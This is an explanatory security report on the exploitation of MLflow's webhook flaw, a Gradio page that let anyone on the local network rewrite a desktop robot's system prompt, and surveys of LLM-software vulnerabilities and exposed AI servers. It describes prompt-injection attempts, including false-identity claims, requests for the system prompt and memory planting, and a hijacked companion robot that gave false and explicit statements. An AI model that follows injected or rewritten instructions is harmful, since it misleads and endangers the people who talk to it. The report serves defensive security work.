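Since version 3.15.0, MLflow has opened the connection and checked the IP address at the other end before sending any part of the request. If the address is internal, MLflow closes the connection. A redirect opens a new connection, which goes through the same check. Changing the DNS result no longer helps an attacker, because MLflow checks the connection it is about to use instead of relying on an earlier lookup.

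This design was right, but the rule for recognising internal addresses had gaps. Some IP addresses in the newer IPv6 format contain an address in the older IPv4 format. MLflow did not always extract the inner address before checking the outer one, so it could treat an internal machine as public. Researchers reported four such bypasses, and MLflow fixed them in version 3.16.0 in September 2026. The advisory recommends that version for networks that use IPv6 or translate between IPv6 and IPv4.

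Owners can also turn off the protection with a setting that allows internal addresses. Developers need this setting to test webhooks on their own machines, but MLflow's maintainers warn against using it in production. A team that copies its test settings to a production server would lose the protection even on the newest version.

### Hours or weeks

The user freeman-bb reported the bypass privately on 12 June 2026. Two weeks later another user, AUTHENSOR, found it independently by reading the code and described it in MLflow's public issue tracker. Two people finding the same mistake within two weeks suggests an attacker could have found it too.

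The CVE record appeared on 17 August. WatchTowr, a security firm that monitors companies' internet-facing systems, saw attacks within hours. How fast this was depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Time until the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | 12 June | About 66 days |
| Public report | 26 June | About 52 days |
| Disclosure, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) | 2 August | About 15 days |
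| CVE record | 17 August | Hours |

Attackers may follow new CVE records more closely than individual projects' issue trackers. Earlier attacks may also have taken place while nobody was looking for them. The last row matters most for an owner who waits for a scanner to report a CVE number, because the scanner could hardly have raised an alert before the attacks began.

MLflow's announcement of version 3.15.0 describes five new features, including image support for models that grade other models' work. It links to a full list of changes but does not mention the security fix, so anyone who read only the announcement had no reason to upgrade quickly.

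CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August and gave US federal agencies until 2 September to fix it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) also came out on 19 August. Two weeks is a short deadline for a large organisation, but exposed servers needed the fix much sooner because attackers were already looking for them.

Attacks came more slowly for the other MLflow flaw that CrowdSec tracked, CVE-2026-2652, which left part of the server open even when its owner had turned on the login. MLflow released a fix in February, and the CVE record followed on 15 May. CrowdSec saw the first attack on 20 July, 66 days after the record, although it had been looking only since 24 June. It then counted attacks from 129 IP addresses in 17 days.

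The webhook flaw may have attracted attackers sooner because it affected servers with default settings and could directly expose cloud credentials. The CVE record also named the test function and the two files that contained the mistake, which saved attackers much of the search. With that description and an ordinary script, an attacker could have exploited the flaw within hours.

### Decoys and real victims

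The most specific public evidence comes from watchTowr's decoy servers. Yordan Ganchev, a specialist at the firm, told Cyber Daily that attackers were using the flaw against MLflow servers in the cloud and trying to get credentials from well-known internal addresses. A decoy normally holds nothing of value, so these attempts do not show how often the attack worked on real servers.

WatchTowr went further in a statement that Arghire quotes, describing attackers using the flaw to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets". Some of them probably succeeded, since the flaw was easy to exploit and a vulnerable server needed no login. However, neither watchTowr nor CISA has named a victim, said how many there were or described what attackers did with any stolen credentials.

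Victims may not notice the theft, since it could look like a webhook test in MLflow's records and the attacker could then use the credentials from another machine. WatchTowr advised owners to check their logs for signs of an attack and to check whether any credentials had been exposed.

Robbie Mueller, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, told Cyber Daily that MLflow's download figures were a poor guide to the number of organisations at risk. Many organisations do not keep a complete list of their MLflow servers or know which ones outsiders can reach. In the worst case he described, an attacker uses the server's cloud account to find and open any other systems that the account's permissions allow.

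Owners can limit this risk before anyone discovers the next flaw by keeping MLflow off the public internet and giving its account only the storage and database permissions it needs, as CrowdSec recommends. If the port's MLflow account can open only the folder of fog models, a thief with its credentials could still damage the forecasts but could not use them to read the port's shipping records.

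## A robot's system prompt rewritten through an open interface

The flaws in Gradio, Chainlit and MLflow mostly exposed files, keys and accounts. On the Reachy Mini Lite, a small desktop robot, an attacker could use a web interface to change the instructions given to the robot's language model. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this at the University of Derby on their own robot. The robot's maker, Pollen Robotics, is now part of Hugging Face, as is Gradio.

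### A robot, a PC and a model in the cloud

The Lite has a camera, microphones, a speaker and a motorised head. It plugs into a PC, which runs a companion application. The application sends the user's speech to a language model on Hugging Face's servers and plays the answers through the robot.

At the start of each session, the application also sends the model a system prompt, the standing instructions for how to behave. The application stores each system prompt in a text file as part of a "personality", and the owner can edit personalities on a Gradio page. According to *Reachy Mini Conversation App*, the project's guide, this page is off unless the owner starts the application with an option that enables it. When the owner applies a personality, the application ends its session with the model and starts a new one with that personality's prompt.

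Suppose a public library puts a Reachy Mini on its children's desk and gives it a personality for recommending books. The robot's PC is on the same Wi-Fi network as the visitors' phones.

Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini goes fully local* (2026) explains how owners can avoid the cloud by running the language model on their own computers. Running it locally would keep the children's conversations inside the library but would not protect the system prompt, because the attack changes the prompt on the PC before any model receives it.

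### An editing page without a login

The server behind the Gradio page accepted connections from other machines on the network, and the functions for saving and applying a personality did not require a login. A visitor with a phone or laptop could therefore save a new personality on the library's PC and apply it. The application did not notify the owner.

Either mistake alone would have been much less serious. If the server had been reachable only from the PC, an attacker would have needed a hostile program running on that PC or a hostile website open in its browser. If the functions had required a login, the visitor could not have used them.

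The attack also depends on whether the Wi-Fi network lets devices contact each other. Many home routers do, and a simple scan then finds the server. Other routers, and most business and guest networks, block traffic between wireless devices. If the library's network did this, visitors could not carry out the attack, but the protection would come from the router, not the application.

The tested version of the application used Gradio 5.23.1, which included the fixes from the Trail of Bits audit. Those fixes made no difference because the application's own developers had written the two editing functions.

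### Eleven failures and two successes

Before trying the editing functions, the researchers tested whether they could change the robot's behaviour through prompt injection, in which an attacker writes a message designed to make a model disregard its instructions. They wrote 11 such messages by hand and sent them as text instead of speech. In some, they claimed a false identity or asked for the system prompt. In others, they tried to trigger tools without permission, get around safety rules or plant false memories.

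| Route | Attempts | Successes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11 | 0 | The model kept to its instructions |
| Editing functions, from the same PC | 1 | 1 | The robot answered in French |
| Editing functions, from another device on the network | 1 | 1 | The robot answered in Spanish |

Saving and applying the new personality took less than two seconds. The change remained after the application restarted, at least in the test from the same PC, so an attacker would not have to repeat the attack.

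The researchers acknowledge that the 11 failures are weak evidence that the model resists prompt injection, because automated tools can try far more messages. One of the 11 attempts also partly worked, as the model accepted a false claim that the speaker was an administrator and saved it to the robot's long-term memory. The researchers counted this as a failure because the robot did nothing unauthorised in that session, but the saved claim could influence a later one.

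The researchers also found that the memory function's description included an instruction not to save sensitive data, but nothing in the code enforced it. When they called the function directly, it accepted a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a diagnosis and part of a card number. This is a real weakness, but it is less closely related to the main attack than the researchers suggest, because they called the function by running code on the PC, which an outsider could not do through the open page.

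### Would the model obey a harmful prompt?

Akingbola and colleagues argue that a model's safety training is "beside the point for this attack path". This is true of the first half of the attack, since the model does not control what the application saves or applies. But the model still has to act on the new prompt, and it might refuse a harmful one. The researchers only had it change language, so they did not test whether it would refuse.

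A case from October 2026 suggests that a model can refuse some harmful instructions and follow others. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a commercial companion robot. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal remotely changed the memory and responses of a reporter's robot, which then told the reporter that both parents had been killed in a car crash and argued that the Earth is flat. The robot still advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands.

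Azdoufal got in through the manufacturer's online service, not through Gradio, and said an attacker could alter the whole fleet at once. With the Reachy Mini, an attacker has to reach each owner's PC separately.

A robot with hostile instructions could do harm just by asking questions. In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling (2026) let his children talk to the wireless model, and his daughter told it her name within seconds. She soon named her siblings and pointed them out to the camera. Children at the library's desk might answer just as readily if an attacker rewrote the prompt to make the robot ask where they live.

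Akingbola and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use the camera and microphones for surveillance, but they did not test this. The standard tools in the project's guide let the model take and analyse a picture, turn the robot's head and play dances. None of them sends pictures to an outsider, so an attacker would need another way to get the images out.

### A website that could save but not apply

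An attacker outside the library could reach one of the two functions through somebody's browser. In a test on 21 July 2026, the researchers opened a page from a different origin that automatically sent a form to the robot's application. The saving function accepted the form, but the applying function did not.

The difference came from how the functions read incoming data. Browsers let any website send a simple form to another server, but most other kinds of request need the server's permission first. The saving function accepted data labelled as plain text, which a simple form can send. The applying function required data labelled as JSON, which needs permission, and the server did not give it. This protection was probably accidental, since neither function checked where requests came from.

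A hostile website could therefore save a personality on the library's PC, but someone would still have to select it. The researchers found no evidence that the application loads a saved personality by itself. They suggest that DNS rebinding, which worked against MLflow, might let a website reach the function that applies a personality too, but they did not test this.

They scored the main flaw and the cross-origin flaw separately, and both came to 6.5, which is medium:

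| | Main flaw | Cross-origin saving |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | On the local network (0.62) | Anywhere (0.85) |
| Does a user have to do something? | No (0.85) | Yes, open a page (0.62) |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Impact (high harm to integrity) | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Score | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The scores match because the two advantages have the same value. But the second flaw is less serious, since a saved personality does nothing until someone applies it. Rating that flaw's harm to integrity as low would give it a score of 4.3.

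The researchers call the main flaw's score of 6.5 cautious because DNS rebinding might extend the whole attack to the internet. By the formula, the score would still be 6.5, because the attacker could then be anywhere but a user would have to open a hostile page.

### The same omission in other projects

To find out whether other developers leave out the login, Akingbola and colleagues searched GitHub for robot projects that use language models and have a web interface. They looked for three Python tools: Gradio, FastAPI (a library for building web servers) and Streamlit (which, like Gradio, turns Python code into web pages). They read the code of each genuine application they found:

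| Stage of the survey | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Examined | 59 |
| Genuine robot applications | 12 |
| Still available for the security check | 11 |
| Offered functions that changed something without a login | 10 |

One of the ten applications let anyone who could reach the server drive a robot's motors, and another let them shut down a receptionist robot. The eleventh used Streamlit, which accepts connections from other machines by default and does not add a login. The researchers counted it separately because its developer had not chosen to expose it.

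With only eleven applications, the true share without a login could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because the researchers could find only public code that GitHub's search covers. Most importantly, hobbyists and students built the projects, and they may reasonably skip a login on a robot that never leaves their desk. The figure also combines three tools, so it is not a failure rate for Gradio.

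The survey does support the narrower conclusion that developers who use these tools often leave out the login when nothing makes them add one. Two vulnerability records show the same omission outside hobby projects. Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi network of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot could watch its cameras and control its movements, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), which gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2577* (2026), which has the maximum score of 10, describes both of the Reachy Mini's mistakes in Nanobot, an AI agent program. Nanobot's WhatsApp connection was open to the network without a login, so a stranger could read and send the user's messages.

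### Whose mistake it was

The companion application's developers overrode Gradio's local-only default in the code that starts the editing page, and they also chose to let anyone save and apply a personality. They evidently knew about the safer setting, because the same application's hardware service accepted only local connections on the researchers' PC.

Akingbola and colleagues describe the open setting as an "isolated oversight", but elsewhere they argue that the flaw is part of a general pattern and not specific to Pollen Robotics. They say developers open a server to the network for convenience while testing, and the product then ships with that setting and no login.

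Hugging Face's guide for Reachy Mini app developers, *Building & Publishing Apps*, partly supports the second explanation. Its sample settings page listens on every network connection and has no login, although the guide recommends such pages for entering API keys. Owners of the wireless robot have to open the page from another device, so it must be reachable over the network. Lite owners can open it on the PC that runs the application, so using the same sample for both models exposes the Lite unnecessarily.

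The two models therefore need different fixes. Limiting the server to local connections, as the researchers recommend, would stop the network attack on the Lite without inconveniencing most owners. The same limit would lock out the owner of the wireless model, so that model needs a login. Gradio's built-in login might not be enough, because an application can add functions that the login does not cover.

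Trail of Bits takes the view that Gradio's users cannot be expected to configure such protection. That is a fair defence of a hobbyist, but a weak one of Pollen Robotics, whose parent company commissioned the audit. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini documentation* calls the Lite "the developer version", while Akingbola and colleagues call it a consumer robot. A developer may be better able to notice an open server, but the people around the robot have no way of knowing about it.

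### The response so far

The researchers reported the flaw privately to Pollen Robotics before submitting their paper. They do not mention a reply, and there appears to be no CVE number or announced fix. The file with the two editing functions is still in the project's current code, but the developers may have fixed the flaw by changing those functions. The exact version the researchers tested is no longer in the public repository because someone has rewritten its history.

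Pollen Robotics had some warning, because Geerling wrote in February 2026 that the robot's "open by default" interfaces could become a route for attacks and that he wished for at least a basic password. The company has since fixed a related flaw in the robot's background service that let strangers upload files of any type without a login. OSV's *CVE-2026-55419* (2026) lists version 1.8.2 as the fix. Hugging Face, by contrast, did not answer a report of missing authentication in LeRobot, its software library for robots, according to GitHub's *GHSA-472g-659m-76xf* (2025).

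Akingbola and colleagues recommend that the application require a login, accept only local connections, check the origin of each request, and immediately tell the owner about any change of personality. Until there is a fix, owners of the Lite can leave the editing page off or use the PC's firewall to block other machines from connecting to it. They should also check their saved personalities, because an update might not delete one that an attacker added.

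## How common the flaws and the exposed servers are

Researchers found the flaws described so far by examining particular pieces of software, so these findings do not show how common such flaws are. Others have counted either published security advisories or the servers that anyone on the internet can reach.

### The most common weaknesses

For Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, the starting point was 295 advisories in GitHub's database that mention language models or related tools. All date from January 2025 to January 2026. An advisory usually carries one or more codes from MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The researchers found 99 different codes, and the ten most common cover these weaknesses:

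| Weakness | What goes wrong | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The program runs an attacker's text as part of its own code | 24 |
| Command injection | The system runs an attacker's text as a command | 22 and 19 (two codes) |
| Unsafe loading of data | A file runs code when the program loads it | 22 |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in a user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | A user reaches files outside the permitted folder | 18 |
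| Slow text-matching rules | A crafted text stalls the program | 14 |
| No limit on resources | One user can claim too much memory or time | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | The program exhausts the machine | 11 |
| SQL injection | The database runs an attacker's text as a query | 11 |

Command injection is the most common weakness, with 41 advisories, if none is counted twice. It has two codes, one for commands in general and one for operating system commands, and an advisory could carry both. Server-side request forgery appeared in Gradio, Chainlit and MLflow but is not among the ten most common weaknesses, so at most 11 advisories list it. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

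The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models, but this result depends partly on their method. People who write advisories choose codes from an existing catalogue, so they would probably file a new kind of mistake under the nearest existing code.

Two researchers labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand to capture what the codes leave out. They used a list of ten risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. An advisory could have several labels. The most common was "supply chain", which applied to 44 advisories, but it is so broad that it could fit a flaw in almost any library that other software uses. "Excessive agency", which applied to 20, is more informative. It means the software lets the model do more than is safe. Ten advisories received both this label and "prompt injection", meaning that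 an attacker's text could steer a model that was able to take harmful actions.

### What a keyword search catches

Shifat and colleagues found their advisories by searching for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They checked the results and found that 35 of the 295 advisories concerned software with little or no connection to language models, so they left these out of the hand-labelled sample. The table above still includes them.

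The search also missed relevant flaws. The keywords the researchers name do not include Gradio, Chainlit or MLflow, so an advisory about a file-reading flaw in Gradio might count only if its text mentioned a language model.

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 2.2 million developer discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face and found that keyword searches miss security discussions and also return unrelated ones. Only about 1% of the discussions contained a security keyword such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", but a classifier they trained on labelled examples classified 14% as being about security. Of the 252 Hugging Face discussions that contained a keyword, only 80 were about security.

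The gap between 1% and 14% may be smaller for advisories, which use more standard language than discussions do. The researchers also counted accidental problems as security issues, so the 14% does not measure how common exploitable flaws are. Still, a broader selection rule can change a total greatly. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025 alone, about seven times as many as the 295 advisories.

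Even a perfect search would find only reported flaws, and reports come in bursts. Gradio issued all its advisories on the audit's findings on one day in October 2024, so a chart of advisories would show a sharp rise that month, even though the software had just become safer.

### Flaws that pass through the model

Suppose a brewery has a chatbot that answers questions about its stock. A language model turns each question into a database query, and the application runs the query. The chatbot also lets users download price lists. It has two flaws:

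| | Query flaw | Download flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | A question that leads the model to write a harmful query | A file name that leads out of the price list folder |
| What the model does | Writes the query | Nothing |
| What causes the harm | The database runs the query | The server sends a private file |
| Would the attack work if the model answered every question with "Hello"? | No | Yes |

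*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws that attackers exploit through the model from flaws that don't involve it. One example of the first kind is in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chatbot built with Gradio. Its developers had switched off the setting that removes dangerous code from chat messages, so a script in the model's answer could run in a user's browser. A path traversal flaw in Open WebUI, another chat interface, did not involve the model.

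The researchers took the 230 open-source projects that huntr lists and found 2,888 known flaws in them. Five researchers then worked out by hand how an attacker would exploit each one:

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to language models | 2,772 |
| In language-model software, but the attack does not need the model | 75 |
| The attack needs the model | 41 |

The attack needed the model for 41 of the 116 flaws in language-model software, or 35%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not count a flaw as needing the model if the evidence was unclear. Huntr's list includes many general-purpose tools, so it means little that the 41 flaws are only 1.4% of all 2,888.

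In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, as in the brewery. In another seven, the model chose a tool or supplied the values for it. The remaining seven involved how the application displayed or interpreted the model's answer.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 have a critical rating. This is plausible, because an attacker who can get a server to run code often controls the whole machine. It is less clear how much worse these flaws are than others in language-model software, because the difference in the share of critical flaws is 15.5 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 28.8 in its results section.

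Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of coding mistake, while Ma and colleagues describe a distinct kind of vulnerability. Both can be right, because Shifat and colleagues rank the mistakes developers made, while Ma and colleagues classify flaws by how an attacker reaches them. In ChuanhuChatGPT, for example, the mistake was ordinary cross-site scripting, but the script arrived in the model's answer. By Ma and colleagues' count, about two-thirds of the 41 flaws are familiar kinds of injection, which fits this explanation.

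The correct repair for a flaw changed a median of 43 lines of code when the attack needed the model and 14 when it did not. Ma and colleagues also had AI agents attempt the repairs. On average, the agents fixed 26% of the flaws whose attacks needed the model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other flaws in language-model software. Stronger models have come out since, so these success rates are probably out of date.

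A failed attempt to fix ChuanhuChatGPT shows why such repairs are difficult. An agent made the model's answers harmless in the step that normally prepares them for display, but messages that already had their final formatting skipped that step, so one version of the attack still worked. The project's developers instead restored the check at the point of display, which every message passes through.

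An attacker could exploit nearly all the Gradio, Chainlit and MLflow flaws described earlier even if the model only ever answered "Hello". The attack on the robot is harder to classify because it did rely on the model, but only to follow the new system prompt.

### Public servers in April 2025

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for signs of 15 frameworks, such as a framework's usual port number and web page title. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 public services. Almost half ran Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.

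They identified Gradio services by port 7860 and the word "Gradio" in the page title, and found 9,729. This method probably misses most Gradio applications, including the hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face Spaces. Developers can choose another port or title, and visitors reach applications on Spaces or behind Gradio share links through addresses that Hugging Face or Gradio provides.

More than 40% of the services used unencrypted connections. To test access, the researchers took a random sample of services from 13 of the frameworks and sent each one standard requests without logging in:

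| Framework | Services found | Sampled | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 (16%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 (11%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (3%) |
| Jan | 28,445 | 380 | 5 (1%) |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |

Hou and colleagues do not give an overall share, but applying each framework's rate to its total suggests that about 133,000 services, or 43%, would have answered. Ollama servers make up 94% of those, and only 5% of the other services would have answered.

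SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama, like Gradio, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and it does not require a login. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 57% of Ollama servers answered requests to generate text, using the owner's hardware to do so.

Gradio's 16% is much harder to interpret. Only endpoints that give information about the system answered successfully, while all requests to generate text, handle files or use the task queue failed. Many Gradio servers replied that the request was malformed, probably because each application expects its own inputs in its own order. So the test doesn't show that strangers could use the model on 16% of these servers, or that the other 84% had a login. Many Gradio applications are also public on purpose.

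About 28% of the sampled Ollama servers responded at the address for deleting a model. The researchers sent only harmless requests, so they did not confirm that a stranger could delete one.

A count of reachable servers can be misleading. Open WebUI has the second-highest total in the scan, but almost none of the sampled servers answered. The security company Intruder found the same pattern in a separate investigation, where only 24 of more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers lacked a login, compared with 1,652 of more than 5,200 Ollama servers (Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*).

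### Decoys and duplicates

Some of the 320,102 services were probably not real model servers. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name and only two IP addresses. They attribute such clusters to automated hosting with identical settings. Two machines could hardly run thousands of separate models, so some of these services may be decoys or the same server answering under different names.

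In *Ollama Drama*, the internet-scanning company Censys counted about 10,600 Ollama servers later in 2025 that it could identify with high confidence, compared with 155,423 in the April scan. More than half of the hosts were on one of Amazon's networks, and Censys suspected that many were decoys. With 10,600 Ollama servers instead of 155,423, the estimate that 43% of services would answer without a login would fall to about 10%.

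The number of exposed servers found also depends on how long the scan runs. SentinelLABS worked with Censys to scan for Ollama over several months. A total collected over that long includes servers that were online only briefly, and it may count a server twice if its address changes.

### The count in 2026

*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a newer count by Censys, which found 267,915 IP addresses exposing at least one of 44 AI products to the internet in July 2026, 63% more than the 164,088 it found in October 2025. This total is not directly comparable with the higher one from Hou and colleagues' scan, because Censys counted addresses instead of services and covered different products.

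The growth rate is more reliable than the total. In a preview, Censys (2026) reported more than 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. The final total was 9% lower, but the growth rate was almost the same.

The automation tool n8n, which can connect AI agents to other services, accounts for much of the current total, running on 113,926 of the addresses. These servers store credentials for the services they connect to. Roughly 77,000 of them, or 76% of those that reveal their version, run a version affected by at least one flaw with a score of 9.0 or higher. As Sabin (2026) points out in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, this does not establish that attackers could exploit them. For example, the flaw may be in a feature that the owner has turned off, or an attacker may need an account.

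Exposure can also change within weeks. Two control panels for the AI agent OpenClaw were online six days after the first release that included one, in January 2026. By 7 April there were 85,478. Sabin's later figure is just over 54,000, so an annual scan could easily have missed the peak.

Old versions disappear much more slowly, as Horizon3 saw with outdated Spaces. Censys tracked four widely used business products, none of them an ML web framework, from January 2024 to May 2026. The share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Many of these servers are probably abandoned, so new releases and warnings have little effect on them. Owners who still maintain their servers can upgrade faster. For Cleo's file transfer software, a median of 1.9% of servers upgraded each month until CISA listed two critical flaws as exploited and a ransomware gang claimed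 attacks. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers still online had upgraded.
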